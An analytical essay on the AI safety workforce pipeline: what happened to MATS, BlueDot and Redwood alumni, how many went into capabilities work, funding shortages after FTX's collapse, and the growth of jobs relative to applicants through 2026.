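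Bergal acknowledged that her team had found some respondents through field-building organisations, and that people may have been primed to think of projects Coefficient Giving funded because Coefficient Giving was asking. A bigger problem for judging the programmes is that the survey covered only people who had stayed. If a university group inspired 82 people, its success rate depends on whether it had reached 500 students or 50,000, and the survey can't show which.

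Bergal also asked a few people in the field for their career stories, which show why credit is so hard to divide. Max Nadeau described going to a small retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022 as "extremely random". Someone there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp, and he stayed in the area for six weeks instead of the three days he had planned. The bootcamp led to an internship at Redwood, where he got to know the person who later hired him at Coefficient Giving.

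If the retreat, the bootcamp and the internship were all necessary for Nadeau's career, the organizers of each can truthfully take credit for all of it, and adding up their claims would count it three times. People also rank their influences in surprising ways. Of seven influences, Kidd ranked his university's effective altruism group first and the research phase of MATS last.

### How many went into capabilities work

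The best evidence on how many people do capabilities work comes from MATS, because neither BlueDot nor Arb published a count. The MATS figures don't agree very well. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents said they worked on capabilities. The next year, in the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that about 2% of all alumni were doing capabilities work at frontier labs.

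A comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, apparently also by Kidd, puts the ratio of MATS alumni in safety roles to those in capabilities roles at eight to one. If 80% of alumni work in safety, 10% work in capabilities, five times the earlier estimate. Both figures could be right if many of the people in capabilities roles work outside the frontier labs, but the comment doesn't explain the difference.

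Clay's study has no breakdown by lab or role. He has separately estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not on explicitly safety-focused teams. Some presumably did neither safety nor capabilities research, since labs also employ lawyers and security staff.

### What an employer's name leaves out

The three early alumni who told MATS that they worked on capabilities described rather different jobs. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which is clearly capabilities work because pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. Another described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which includes both safety and capabilities work. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to boost AI safety, and it is unclear why that person chose the capabilities label.

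Someone with the mixed job could just as easily have chosen "alignment" and been counted among the 78%. Knowing the employer would not have helped classify the job, because Anthropic also employs Johannes Treutlein and Fabien Roger, two alumni of these programmes who clearly work on safety.

Labs also reorganise, which can put a researcher's classification out of date. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and dissolved it in May 2024. A team member correctly listed as a safety researcher in January 2024, when BlueDot was surveying its alumni, would have needed rechecking by the summer. Rai Pokorny, the AI Safety Camp alumnus who had been on the team, stayed at OpenAI and later published on how models should handle conflicting instructions. That work improves safety by making models harder to hijack, but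 it also makes them more attractive to business customers.

Even a full job description might not show whether someone did safety or capabilities work. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out that people in the field seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has been good for safety. The technique made chatbots both better behaved and much more useful, so two careful people could classify an engineer who worked on it differently.

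### One safety researcher for five capabilities researchers

Kidd's defence of MATS allowed for some participants going into capabilities work. In May 2023 MATS estimated that one more median fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy problems left to solve.

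Suppose one safety researcher makes up for the harm of r capabilities researchers. A programme then does good overall as long as it sends fewer than r people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety. If r is five, the net benefit disappears when 83% of the alumni in the two groups work on capabilities. If r is one, it disappears at 50%. If a capabilities researcher does ten times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, r is 0.1, and it disappears at about 9%.

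With eight safety workers for each capabilities worker, MATS does more good than harm unless one capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. The argument therefore holds at a rate far less generous than Kidd's. The comment that is the source of the eight-to-one ratio gives an even more optimistic estimate of r, about 100, though it says ten isn't crazy.

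The reading course is harder to judge because nobody has published what the other 219 people were doing, and the result depends heavily on the exchange rate, r. If r is 1, more than 123 of them would have to work on capabilities to outweigh the 123 in safety, which seems unlikely. If r is 0.1, 13 would be enough, which is entirely possible.

MATS's reasons for its rate are not very convincing when applied to the alumni who worry critics most. An alumnus on Anthropic's pretraining team, for example, is not working on image generation. The rate also compares the median safety researcher with the median capabilities researcher, but someone who gets through a selective fellowship and then into a frontier lab is probably well above the median for capabilities.

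Another commenter on Bergal's post defended MATS with a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The ratio falls from ten to one to seven to one, which the commenter considered much better. But this assumes that the ratio is what matters. By that measure, MATS would do no harm even if it sent ten people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety, because the ratio would stay at ten to one. Someone who thinks the danger depends on how fast capabilities advance would still worry about the 500 additional capabilities researchers.

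Medians also don't reflect the rare person who has a far larger effect than everyone else. One critic argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of earlier efforts to get people interested in AI risk, and that if these labs are counted, such efforts have probably been strongly harmful so far. Oliver Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious. He argued that if the labs count as a harm, then the benefits must include a community that has worried about the problem in public for years and that people now turn to for ideas.

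Bergal found the criticism unpersuasive for similar reasons. She doubted that the world had lost much useful time because of the labs' head start, and thought that without the movement people would be facing the same risks more blindly. She also expected new programmes to speed up AI much less than early ones might have, since so much money and talent now go into AI anyway. That last point is strong for a bootcamp in 2026 but somewhat weaker for one in early 2022, before ChatGPT.

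All these sums use the number of people in each kind of work, when they should use the number each programme added. A programme does no extra harm if a fellow would have built language models anyway, and no extra good if a fellow would have worked on safety anyway, except perhaps by getting them started sooner. It does the most good when someone who would have joined a pretraining team works on safety instead, because that adds a safety researcher and removes a capabilities researcher. MATS thought most of its fellows would have gone into AI regardless, so it may have had quite a few such fellows, but nobody has counted them.

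MATS did worry that it could help some people reach capabilities jobs sooner. It gave fellows access to scientists at frontier labs, which could attract ambitious AI researchers who didn't care much about safety. These researchers would also take places from people who did care. To discourage them, MATS paid well below what its median fellow could earn as an industry intern and made applicants answer demanding questions about AI safety.

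### Whether safety work at the labs helps

Habryka doubts that safety staff at frontier labs should count as a benefit, as they have so far in this comparison. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, he asked whether progress on safety would be any different if the people doing applied safety work at the labs had never worked there. He considered Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, about as aligned as anything Anthropic was building. He granted that safety researchers had produced evidence of how hard alignment is, but he thought that having so many of them at the labs had done enormous damage to progress on safety by pressuring people to understate the difficulty and the danger.

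He had worried about this before. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes him as "quite worried" about Anthropic's alignment plan, and this worry was part of his reasoning for closing the offices Lightcone ran for people in the field.

Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work was not worthless. He wanted more people working on the safety of more dangerous future models, both at Anthropic and at the company behind Kimi. He agreed that the rapid growth of AI companies was bad for the world, but thought it would be worse if the number of safety researchers did not keep up, because the field had to keep lowering the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to build a system safely.

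The comparison with Kimi K2 is weaker than it looks because its developers could use alignment methods that other labs had published. A well-behaved Chinese model may therefore partly result from the work Habryka considers useless. His claim about pressure to understate the risk is harder to test and, I think, more worrying. People who depend on a company for their salary and influence have obvious reasons to soften their criticism of it.

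The disagreement is more concrete for training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Some start-ups sell environments to labs as a way to make models safer. One commenter defended this kind of work because it makes deliberate misbehaviour easier to spot. Current models often write insecure code by accident, so an insecure program is little evidence of deliberate misbehaviour. If accidents were very rare, it would be a warning sign. The commenter conceded that such work could also make AI companies look more competent than they are and prevent some useful early scares.

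Habryka said he could imagine environments that helped safety, but expected most to be ordinary capabilities work with a safety label. His example was an environment for navigating Wikipedia, which a start-up might advertise as a way to reduce false statements. His warning about labels seems right, and it applies to job titles too.

His objection makes a bigger difference to the sums than the alumni who openly work on capabilities. By Kidd's 2025 estimates, 80% of MATS alumni worked in safety, including 22% who did so at for-profit companies, which leaves 58% elsewhere. Take the higher figure of 10% for capabilities. If safety work at companies does neither good nor harm, there are still almost six people helping for each one doing harm. If it does as much harm as capabilities work, the ratio falls to less than two to one. (This exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some of those companies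 are not frontier labs.)

The person who recruited for MIRI between 2018 and 2020 told Kidd that in his position they would be very alarmed by how many alumni worked on safety at for-profit companies. Kidd said he could understand the view that this work was "safetywashing", though he disagreed. He also admitted that some of the companies his alumni were joining might later be seen as harmful. The safety community had not shunned OpenAI when the recruiter's participant went there.

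Another critic asked why scarce charitable money should pay to find and train staff for extremely rich companies. Kidd answered that MATS picks some mentors for diversity, includes people with differing views on the committee that selects mentors, and requires people to declare conflicts of interest. These are reasonable protections against letting the labs set the research agenda, but they aren't a reason for charities, rather than the labs, to pay for the training.

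## The shortage of positions in 2022 and 2023

In 2021 Adam Shimi said that safety research had plenty of money but too few places to do it. For most of 2022 there was even more money. In late February the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, publicly launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. FTX collapsed in November, so people who finished a MATS fellowship in early 2023 faced a very different job market from those who finished the reading course in spring 2022.

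### What the Future Fund had been paying for

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June 2022. Seventy-six of these, worth $20 million, were for AI.

Some of the money went straight to newcomers. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of at least $100,000 each to make grants with, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Through them, more than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety, and other people got grants to change careers. The fund also put up to $490,000 into ML Safety Scholars, so it was both paying to train newcomers and giving some of them their first research grants.

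The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that it looked as if the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants". Many recipients also had to return donations that FTX had made after 11 August.

One later estimate puts the Future Fund's AI safety grants between February and August 2022 at about $32 million, though some of that may never have been paid out. Open Philanthropy, probably the field's largest funder, gave about $46 million to AI safety in all of 2023, a slower rate than the Future Fund's commitments before the field lost it as a donor.

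### Higher bars at the remaining funders

Open Philanthropy responded by pausing most of its new "longtermist" grants, a category that covers AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. The pause lasted until about the end of December. To decide what to fund afterwards, staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months and worked out how far down the list they could afford to go (Karnofsky, 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*). Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money they had given would have met the new bar.

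He didn't think the other 45% had gone to bad projects, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. The bar rose because FTX's money was gone, Meta's share price had fallen (Open Philanthropy's main donor made his fortune at Facebook) and more people had good proposals. Some work that a funder had recently considered worth funding would now be turned down, which is close to a surplus of talent. But the 55% is a share of dollars across several causes, so it doesn't show how many alignment researchers went without funding.

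Open Philanthropy also had very few people to make grants. Ajeya Cotra, who began making grants there in November 2022, was the only person who focused mainly on funding technical safety research. She spent her first few months assessing applicants who had lost FTX money, most of them academics, and put off an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the replies.

The Long-Term Future Fund mattered more for newcomers who wanted a few months' pay. It paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that monthly applications rose from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, and 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new one. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, wrote in *Reflections on my time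 on the Long-Term Future Fund* that FTX's collapse had brought in more applications and made each decision harder and more consequential.

On 3 July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve, enough for about one month of grants. It had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its new bar.

In August two of the fund's managers appealed for donations in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). They calculated that the fund ought to spend $6.2 million over the next six months and could expect about $2.1 million, including matching money from Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka, another manager, said that a lack of money was blocking a number of solid grants. This was partly because many MATS participants had applied to continue the research they had started on the programme. He considered their applications urgent and better than usual.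 Lawrence Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford.

Donors responded quickly to the appeal. By 13 September they had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which the matching scheme raised to $3.3 million. Linch no longer thought the fund was very short of money for the period the appeal covered, although it could still make good use of more.

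### Why Redwood got smaller

Redwood Research had grown to 15 researchers, or 20 with interns, and by 2023 it had 10. About ten people had left, some in several rounds of layoffs. The FTX Future Fund had awarded Redwood $6.6 million that never arrived, but this may not fully explain the departures.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, gave a different explanation in his reply to a long public critique of the organisation. He thought its most important mistake had been trying to grow too quickly, which he called "an unforced error". Redwood had hired people before it was clear about what kind of research it wanted, and its managers were inexperienced. Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him about this more than once. At the time he had worried that waiting for more clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people the chance to contribute. He expected Redwood to manage each person better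 with fewer staff.

Thomas's account is fairly credible. He was defending his organisation in public, but a chief executive who wanted to save face would have blamed the missing $6.6 million. His account also fits Ryan Kidd's view that Redwood lacked research managers.

Redwood's layoffs hurt trainees' job prospects because it had been hiring from its own bootcamp. Some of the people it laid off were presumably also competing with trainees for the same few jobs.

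### Fourteen newcomers

In 2023 a clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people who had recently become interested in AI safety, most of them six to 18 months earlier, which was roughly when the 2022 cohorts arrived. Several said the reading course had helped them.

Only two of the 14 interviewees had a financially stable job in the field, although many had applied for numerous fellowships and posts. Two others said they did not know how to earn a living from AI safety and could keep going only because they already had enough money. One person wanted to work on interpretability but did not know how to do anything useful, and the people who could have advised them worked at a handful of organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly everyone outside the United States and Britain had nobody nearby who shared their interest, and some thought they would have to move. The interviewer concluded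 that there were far more junior people than the field could absorb.

The interviewer also warned against reading much into the numbers and avoided giving percentages. The sample was small and came mostly from a single online group for AI alignment. The invitation said the interviews would be about people's problems, so anyone who had found a job easily had little reason to volunteer.

The interviews are better evidence of what the difficulty was like than of how common it was. Even from a random sample, two out of 14 would be a weak result, since the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. Someone a year into a new subject would also struggle to find a stable job in most fields.

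### Living on grants

People who could not find a job but wanted to stay in the field usually applied for a grant to do research on their own. A researcher at FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, called this the default path and doubted that it suited most of them. Junior researchers learn by working with better researchers, and someone alone on a grant has no such colleagues. They also have little to put on a CV if the research fails, whereas even a mediocre PhD earns them a title.

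One independent researcher in London had spent nine months building skills and a few more months doing research, and had nearly been hired by DeepMind and Conjecture. The researcher found it hard to know when to drop an idea because feedback came so slowly. Another had given up income and career prospects to work on alignment, and thought that just having colleagues to share the routine coding and catch mistakes would help a lot.

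Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, called independent research a "band-aid" on a much bigger problem. He argued that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, and that this ruled out many of the experienced engineers at technology companies whom the field most needed. He also said, anecdotally, that women were more reluctant than men to work this way. A grantmaker discussing whether to shorten grants thought that even 12 months of funding was "already quite rough", and that many people on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for a job.

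Some grants were large. Habryka aimed to pay about 30% less than a researcher could earn in industry, and the Long-Term Future Fund approved $220,000 for a year of work by Alex Turner, an established alignment researcher it had funded several times before. A newcomer without that record could expect much less. Another person in the field pointed out that funding was still easier to get than in most kinds of independent research, and that many PhD programmes accept fewer than one applicant in ten. The comparison is fair for getting started, but a PhD student usually has several years of support and a supervisor.

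### Between two and 20 people for every place

Hobbhahn argued for more safety organisations in 2023, while he was hiring for Apollo. He thought the applications to Apollo alone included enough good people to start a handful of new organisations. His best guess was that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as positions.

The range depends on what counts as suitable. The figure of two per place covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting work, while the figure of 20 covers those who could do so within half a year with good mentoring. With 50 places, there would be 100 suitable people by the strict standard and 1,000 by the loose one, so between 50 and 950 would miss out.

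He said that this was intuition, that he had no solid method, and that he would love somebody to estimate it properly. He also warned that he was biased, since he had just started an organisation and believed there was a gap to fill. But he had an incentive in the other direction too, because new organisations would compete with Apollo for staff and donations. He had seen a hiring round from the inside, had talked to other employers about the people they turned away, and knew of MATS graduates he would have hired who were struggling to find full-time work, but he kept the underlying numbers private.

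Most of Hobbhahn's impressions came from rejections by MATS, Redwood's bootcamps and employers such as Anthropic and DeepMind. The same person could easily have appeared in all three groups, which would make the pool look bigger than it was. He also didn't say whether "places" meant current vacancies or every job in the field. He estimated that between 100 and 500 people worked full time on alignment. If he meant every job, his upper estimate would imply between 2,000 and 10,000 suitable people. By comparison, MATS had 461 applicants that summer. The higher figures are believable only if a great many capable people at technology companies had never applied for anything, which Hobbhahn thought was likely.

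Another weakness of the estimate of 20 is that it includes people who would need months of good mentoring, and the field was also short of mentors. Those people had the potential to do the work, but a salary alone would not have been enough for most of them to start in 2023. The estimate of two is much closer to a surplus in the ordinary sense, and Hobbhahn was in a good position to make it.

### Money, mentors, agendas or founders

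If there were so many suitable people, it is unclear why employers didn't hire them. Hobbhahn thought the field was underfunded. People looking for grants told him that money was tight, but he acknowledged that large funders told him AI safety was their top priority. One commenter reported that the Center for AI Safety lacked the money to hire and that FAR AI would hire only one research engineer in the following few months. Another replied that an organisation's inability to hire proves a shortage only if its work deserves more funding, and the first commenter later became less sure.

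Cotra's reply to Hobbhahn largely explains the mixed messages. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety but lacked the staff to assess all the plausible proposals. It also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to study or change career, because young organisations with inexperienced founders often ran into complications. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund likewise expected that, even with twice the donations, the fund would favour independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations. New organisations, Hobbhahn's preferred remedy, were therefore the hardest thing to get funded.

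Others thought the real shortage was of mentors. Hobbhahn agreed that this was a huge problem but thought the field could produce more, because junior researchers could become senior and some newcomers had managed people in other jobs or had good judgement about research. Many of the best potential mentors worked at large labs, where they had good pay, strong colleagues and little reason to take on beginners.

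He gave a similar answer to people who said the field needed better research agendas before it needed more organisations. A new group, he said, could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's experiments, or take on projects that existing organisations wanted to hand over, and develop its own ideas later. He knew many people who had never led research but whom he would trust to run an agenda for three to ten others, though he expected them to make mistakes and learn from them.

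Redwood's experience is the best argument against this. Its leaders were able, but they hired before deciding what they were trying to produce, and Redwood ended up smaller, with a number of unhappy former staff. Hobbhahn saw Redwood as mostly a success, because at worst it had produced a lot of talented safety researchers. He also proposed starting much smaller, with two to five people who would work together for about six months and could disband without hard feelings if it went badly. That would avoid some of Redwood's problems, but it would offer a newcomer little more security than an independent grant.

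Founders were scarce too. Running an organisation and doing good research take different skills, and few people have both. Hobbhahn believed many others were "lurking", unwilling to start something themselves but ready to join once someone else committed. One reader objected that anyone capable of founding an organisation could probably do more good as a manager in an existing one. Hobbhahn accepted this was true for most people, but he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years and did not think existing organisations could hire that fast. Another reader doubted this, since large companies usually grow by about the same percentage as small ones and so add more people.

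He also answered the view that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work and the rest hardly matter. He argued that nobody can reliably identify those few in advance, and that they get more done with a team around them. He also saw no reason to think that the right cut-off happened to fall at the few hundred people already employed.

These shortages made each other worse. Someone with a research agenda could not hire without money, and hiring without an experienced manager risked repeating Redwood's mistake. More donations in 2023 would have helped people with good applications on hold at the Long-Term Future Fund almost immediately, but would have done much less for those who needed a year of close supervision.

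### How long the surplus lasted

Throughout this period, more people wanted to work in AI safety than there were positions, including while FTX's money was available. In its open call in early 2022, the FTX Future Fund received more than 1,700 applications across all its causes and funded 4% of them.

The evidence for a surplus of talent is strongest for the period between November 2022 and September 2023. During those months, people whose job was to judge applicants, such as Habryka, Chan and Hobbhahn, kept finding applicants they wanted to support but couldn't. The surplus was among junior people who could do useful work, in most cases with some supervision. There was a shortage of senior people, and Redwood's critics thought the field badly lacked people who could manage a team or set a research direction. Leong's interviewees had described this shortage in 2021, before the FTX collapse,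 and the donations of September 2023 did nothing to fix it.

It is much less clear how many people the shortage kept out of the field. The 14 interviewees were still trying to find positions, and nobody has reported what happened to them next. One of them knew a couple of talented people who had lost interest because of these difficulties and moved to other work. BlueDot's count of its 2022 participants suggests that many people stayed in the field through the shortage, though some of them may have been living on short grants.

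## Jobs and applicants from 2024 to 2026

The donations of September 2023 let some researchers continue their work, but most grants run out within a year. Whether the trainees of 2021 and 2022 could stay in the field depended on how many lasting jobs it created afterwards.

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy. His September 2025 estimate was about 1,100, with 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones.

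The difference is 700 posts in three years, or roughly 230 a year, though some of these posts probably existed in 2022 and McAleese didn't count them. Several hundred people took part in the programmes of 2021 and 2022, and some of them never wanted a job in the field. The 700 posts would probably have been enough for the rest if they had been the only applicants, but many other people applied too.

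### How many of the 700 posts were new

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations. For each one, he checked the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and guessed how many people worked on safety.

McAleese fitted a curve to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of about 21% a year. At that rate the number grows by a factor of 1.77 in three years, so 600 people in 2025 would mean about 340 in 2022, when he had counted 300. If so, about 40 of the extra technical workers in 2025 were people he had missed in 2022.

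The figure of 340 is also uncertain. McAleese used each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so his data show DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This overstates the field's past size and understates its growth, so 340 is probably too high.

A safer way to use his lists is to look at organisations that did not exist in 2022.

| Type of work | Estimate for 2022 | Estimate for 2025 | Part of the 2025 figure at organisations founded since 2023 |
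|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | about 240 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | about 195 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | about 435 |

The new organisations had about 435 posts, or about 145 a year over the three years. A few of these organisations were not entirely new. METR, for example, began as a team inside another organisation and had 31 technical staff.

The other 265 posts were at older organisations, and looser counting probably explains some of them, most clearly in non-technical work. Organisations founded by 2022 had nearly 300 non-technical workers in 2025, about three times McAleese's earlier figure for the whole category. Some had grown, but he also seems to have counted more generously. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* had told him that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, had well under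 ten researchers focused on safety, but he listed 20 there in 2025. He also listed 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

Most complaints about his count of technical workers were that it was too low. Several readers thought there were more than the 40 he listed at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and he agreed that he might have missed staff who worked on safety some of the time. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical safety workers, while the list had 10. The same researcher thought the method missed several Chinese groups and many academics, who may work on safety without belonging to a self-described safety organisation.

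Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and estimated that the current count might be too low by 50–100%, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from using organisations' present size for every earlier year, rather than from adding people he had missed, so the reader's range is probably too high.

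Still, he probably undercounted workers at the labs. If he missed a third of technical workers in both years, the growth rate would be the same, but the field would have gained 450 technical jobs instead of 300. The extra jobs would have helped the 2021 and 2022 trainees only if they could get them.

### Hiring by labs and governments

In August 2024, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* reported that the company's safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, almost doubling in about 20 months. A team member said that any size between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary, which implies that the team had gained between 14 and 24 people, or roughly one a month. These figures exclude people who worked on the safety of current products.

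The boundary has become harder to draw since then. In 2024 the safety team did much of the work on Google's framework for handling severe risks. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that by 2026 this work was spread across a "huge number of teams" at Google. Some of those people surely do safety work full time, and a count based on the safety team would miss them.

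Google DeepMind recruited for the team again in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 it had several kinds of role open. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that some of these roles depend more on engineering than on research experience, though they expected only a very small number of applicants to reach the final round of interviews. Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the summary of an interview with Rohin Shah, who leads the team, by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours.

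When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to set up what became Britain's AI Security Institute, the department responsible for it had one AI researcher. Eleven months later, the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put its technical team at more than 30. McAleese counted 75 people there in 2025, 50 of them technical. The institute now reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Reporters put the whole organisation at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, so one of the two counts is probably out of date or uses a different definition.

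The British institute is unusual. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reported that there were ten bodies of this kind by November 2024, but the American one was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

At least two fellows from the first MATS rounds got jobs at the British institute, so some early trainees benefited from this growth. But the institute also recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its pay limit of £145,000 for everyone below the senior leaders makes recruitment hard, since some candidates could earn millions at an AI company. Junior researchers who had been living on grants would have been happy with much less, so the institute must mostly have struggled to attract people with plenty of other offers.

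Safety teams also sometimes hire from one another. Farquhar and Shah noted with approval that former members of their team now worked on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the British institute. Such a move creates a job for a newcomer only if the old employer hires a newcomer to fill the vacancy.

### Applications grew faster

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd reported that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing by 80% a year, applications to be a mentor by 120%, and what he called deployed research talent by 25%. He did not define deployed research talent, but its growth rate is close to McAleese's 21%. If fellow applications and deployed talent kept growing at these rates for three years, there would be about three times as many applicants for each working researcher as at the start.

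The most recent figures show slower growth. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of completed applications for five rounds.

| MATS round | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Summer rounds attract more people, so it is best to compare them with each other. Summer applications rose by 23% and then by 52%, an average of 37% a year. That is faster than the growth in jobs but well below Kidd's 80%, which is presumably high largely because of the first few years. MATS also changed its application process in 2026, which may have affected what counted as a completed application.

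Of the applicants in the summer of 2026, 569 (26%) had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). The form had no question about the dates of earlier applications, so the data don't show whether any of them went back to 2022.

The competition may also have become better qualified. The share of applicants with a doctorate rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26. It then fell to 8% in the last round, but the education categories for that round add up to only 75%, so the fall may not be real.

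The number of applicants can rise without more good people missing out. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. That is about 1.5 acceptable applicants per place, fewer than the 2 to 20 suitable people per position that Marius Hobbhahn guessed in 2023. His guess was about jobs, though, and the MATS figure may undercount acceptable applicants, because mentors had little reason to rank many people they could not take and MATS had removed most applicants before any mentor saw them.

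The selection process may have rejected some applicants it should have accepted. In three rounds, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. This is partly because nearly everyone with a low score had already been rejected, which makes any relation harder to see. But everything in the application combined explained only 8% to 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. JJ Hepburn suspected in 2021 that some capable people had no way of showing their ability, and given these figures, his suspicion looks reasonable.

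Meanwhile, the number of fellowships has grown. MATS moved to three rounds a year in 2026, and people who run other training programmes counted more than 20 research fellowships that spring. They expected these to take between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows during the year, or about ten for each of the 230 posts a year that McAleese's totals imply. The real ratio of job seekers to openings is lower, because some fellows are students, some do several fellowships, and people who leave the field free up posts. Even if only a quarter of the fellows wanted a job that year, that would be at least 500 people.

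### Five months after a fellowship

The best evidence of how this affected individuals comes from a MATS extension that gave 36 fellows four more months, from April to July 2024, to finish their research. MATS followed up in December and heard from 18 of them. These fellows entered the field after the 2021 and 2022 cohorts, so their experience shows what the job market was like in 2024 rather than what happened to the earlier trainees.

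Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full time on AI safety, and four more were doing some work related to it. Three (17%) had no job. With so few replies, the share of the whole group without a job could easily have been half or twice that.

The 61% figure makes the job market look better than it was, because six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. MATS gave the share at established safety organisations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another, which would be one person or three. One fellow had co-founded the organisation Decode Research.

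Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join a lab, in a technical job unrelated to safety. Fellows worried about job advertisements that asked for three to five years of engineering experience, and some wondered whether repeating MATS was their best realistic option.

MATS partly blamed its own career support for the unemployment and promised more coaching. It also acknowledged that there were fewer safety positions than interested researchers. Coaching can help one fellow get a job ahead of another, but it doesn't increase the number of jobs. The unemployment occurred even as Google DeepMind's safety team was growing by more than a third in a year.

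### The skills that employers lacked

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts for MATS, and sorted safety researchers into three types. Connectors develop new ideas about AI safety and turn them into research agendas. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful but are best at managing people and projects.

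Safety teams at frontier labs mostly wanted experienced Iterators. These teams had a long backlog of experiments, and their huge codebases could overwhelm anyone who wasn't a strong software developer. Organisations with fewer than ten people also wanted Iterators, though less experienced ones. Once an organisation approached 20 people, it badly needed an Amplifier, because its founders could no longer manage everyone.

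Few organisations wanted to hire Connectors. A small organisation usually exists to pursue the ideas of one Connector, its founder, and has little use for a second. One interviewee complained about the many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be Connectors, and yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. Funders saw plenty of talented people asking for grants to work alone, but wanted more of them to work on established problems and fewer to propose new agendas.

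The early MATS rounds and Refine both set out to train Connectors. Two years later, employers said they had little use for more of them, which was awkward for some of the people who had trained in 2022. Redwood's engineering bootcamp was much closer to what employers wanted.

By the end of 2025, employers were mainly short of senior people. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The shortage of mentors that Evan Hubinger had described in 2021 was still holding back even well-funded organisations. They hired people who needed almost no supervision, and many promising juniors never got a job where they would have learned to work that way.

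When a bad hire would do serious damage, employers rely on people they trust. Candidates benefited most from having worked directly with the employer or with a safety researcher whose judgement the employer knew, which counted for more than interviews, qualifications or even publications. MATS has an interest in this finding, since fellowships provide that kind of reference, but in its own selection data, references from AI safety organisations also predicted admission better than any other kind.

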